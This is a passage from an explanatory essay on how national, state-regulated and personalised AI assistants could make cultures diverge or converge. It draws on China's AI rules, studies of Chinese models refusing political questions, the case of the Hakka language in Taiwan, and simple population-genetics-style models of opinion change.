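A country could avoid both problems by training from scratch on text that local people wrote, as Korea's independence rule encourages, but this doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the culture. The Indian models in the study by Agarwal and colleagues were no closer to Indian norms than global models.

### When people have no choice

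When people can choose their assistant, a national one has to compete for users. Sensor Tower found that users are increasingly willing to switch between models, and A-dot's losses show that a domestic company has no guaranteed audience. Koreans can switch to another assistant if a domestic one's drafts sound wrong to them.

People in mainland China can't legally and easily use assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The companies don't offer them there, and the state blocks ChatGPT. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Several Chinese companies compete on quality and price, but all of them must follow these rules. The state therefore has a say in any chatbot that people in China use without getting around the blocks.

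The clearest effect is on political questions. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere about Chinese politics, and found that the Chinese models refused to answer much more often and gave shorter answers. A refusal takes away one source users might have learned from, but doesn't pull them towards any opinion. We can also infer little from these refusals about everyday advice on marriage or work, where an assistant could shape norms without mentioning politics.

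Under such rules, the assistant promotes what the state prefers, so its accuracy about the population hardly matters. Suppose respect for authority averages 5 worldwide and 6 in a country whose government wants 8. With λ = 0.1, the top of the range for lasting changes of opinion, the country's average rises only to 6.2. But if each generation starts where the last one ended, the average reaches 7.3 after ten generations, and the country's distance from the world average more than doubles. A government that wanted 5 would make its country converge with the world by the same method.

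So compulsion can make cultures diverge or converge, but either way it reduces differences within the country, because it pushes every region toward the same target. It may also fail, since North Koreans kept saying "hamburger" under far harsher rules than these.

Some effects of China's rules on AI models could reach users in other countries. A foreign developer who adapts a Chinese base model starts with whatever behavior the rules put into it, and further training on a trillion tokens of Arabic might not remove a tendency to avoid certain questions about China.

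### Whose culture a national model learns

A national assistant may write in a style that is foreign to a minority within the country. Imagine a country in which 90% of people prefer an indirectness of 4 and a minority of 10% prefers 8. An assistant that reproduces the national average writes at 4.4. With λ = 0.5, each group moves halfway toward the assistant, so the majority ends up at 4.2 and the minority at 6.2. The national average doesn't change, so the country remains as different from the rest of the world as before. But the gap between the two groups halves, and the minority moves nine times as far as the majority.

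*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) examines this problem for Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. Hakka was losing speakers long before chatbots. Chang cites a study of national surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 that linked the loss to television, marriage with people from other groups, and families moving away from areas where most people spoke Hakka. These factors resemble the forces in the earlier models because they bring in outside variants and break up the local majority.

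An assistant could add to them through convenience. If it answers well in Mandarin and badly in Hakka, people who value Hakka may still switch to Mandarin to get something done. Each switch also leaves a little less Hakka text for training the next model, so the gap in quality could persist or grow. Even small additions might matter to a language in this position. In the model of one-way influence, with moderate conformity, a local norm survived when the foreign source supplied 5% of what people copied and disappeared at 6%. But a bilingual family could use Mandarin with the assistant and Hakka at dinner.

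A fluent Hakka assistant would bring a different risk, because it might replace Hakka's several regional varieties with one standard, perhaps based on the variety with the most written text. Hakka would stay distinct from Mandarin, but its varieties would become more alike. If schools then taught from the assistant's text, children would learn that narrower version as the correct one.

The same technology could help revive the language. People whose grandparents spoke Hakka could ask questions in Mandarin and get Hakka words, recordings and explanations in reply. Speech interfaces would help because Hakka is mostly spoken rather than written. An assistant that let people complete ordinary tasks in Hakka could bring the language back into parts of life where Mandarin has replaced it.

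Chang expects the outcome to depend partly on whether Hakka communities can correct the system and decide how it uses their recordings. Adding cultural material may not be enough. In a 2025 experiment that Chang cites, giving language models web search improved their scores on cultural facts, but did not make them seem more familiar with the culture and sometimes made their answers more stereotyped. Communities also disagree among themselves, so an official panel of experts could impose its own variety on everyone else.

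Chang presents all this as eight propositions for others to test, and doesn't claim that AI has already changed how anyone speaks Hakka. In one test, Hakka speakers would do the same task with a good and a poor Hakka assistant, and researchers would record how often they switched to Mandarin. In another, models would rewrite texts from several varieties of Hakka, and researchers would check whether the results became more alike. The first test would be more useful for studying the language's survival, and the second for studying its internal variety. Neither would show whether parents speak Hakka to their children, a practice Chang says AI can't replace.

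### Personal assistants against national ones

An assistant could also adapt to each user regardless of nationality. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, a personalised assistant takes a share ρ of its new material from its own user. If the rest comes from everyone in the world, the difference between two countries' averages shrinks by the same factor as the difference between two people.

A personalised assistant with ρ = 0.7 therefore preserves national differences as well as a national assistant with κ = 0.7, and preserves more of the differences between individuals. The table extends the earlier example, with λ = 0.5 and an initial cultural F_ST of 0.08. For personalised assistants, ρ = 2/3.

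| Type of assistant | Distance between countries | Distance within countries | F_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared assistant | 0.5 times the original | 0.5 times | 0.08 |
| Accurate national assistants (κ = 1) | unchanged | 0.5 times | 0.26 |
| Personalised, with the rest from the whole world | 0.75 times | 0.75 times | 0.08 |
| Personalised, with the rest from the user's own country | unchanged | 0.75 times | 0.13 |

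The last row looks best for anyone who values both kinds of variety. That arrangement also helps the minority in the earlier example, because an assistant that learns from its user learns some of the minority's style too.

The formula omits some limits of personalisation. An assistant can't learn a style the user doesn't have yet, so a new graduate who asks how to write to a boss will get the default style. It may also learn the wrong style, since people type short commands to a chatbot that they would never send to a superior. And an assistant that guesses a user's style from their name or language again relies on stereotypes.

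Personal assistants could also weaken national norms in a way that doesn't show in the averages at first. They mostly reflect each user's own habits, so they may weaken the pull of the majority, which a national assistant can strengthen. In the model of two societies with a migration rate of 0.1, where people observe three others, a conformity strength of 0.25 keeps the difference between the societies (F_ST) at about 0.14. If personal assistants lowered conformity strength to 0.2, migration would slowly erase that difference, even though no assistant had pushed anyone towards a foreign style.
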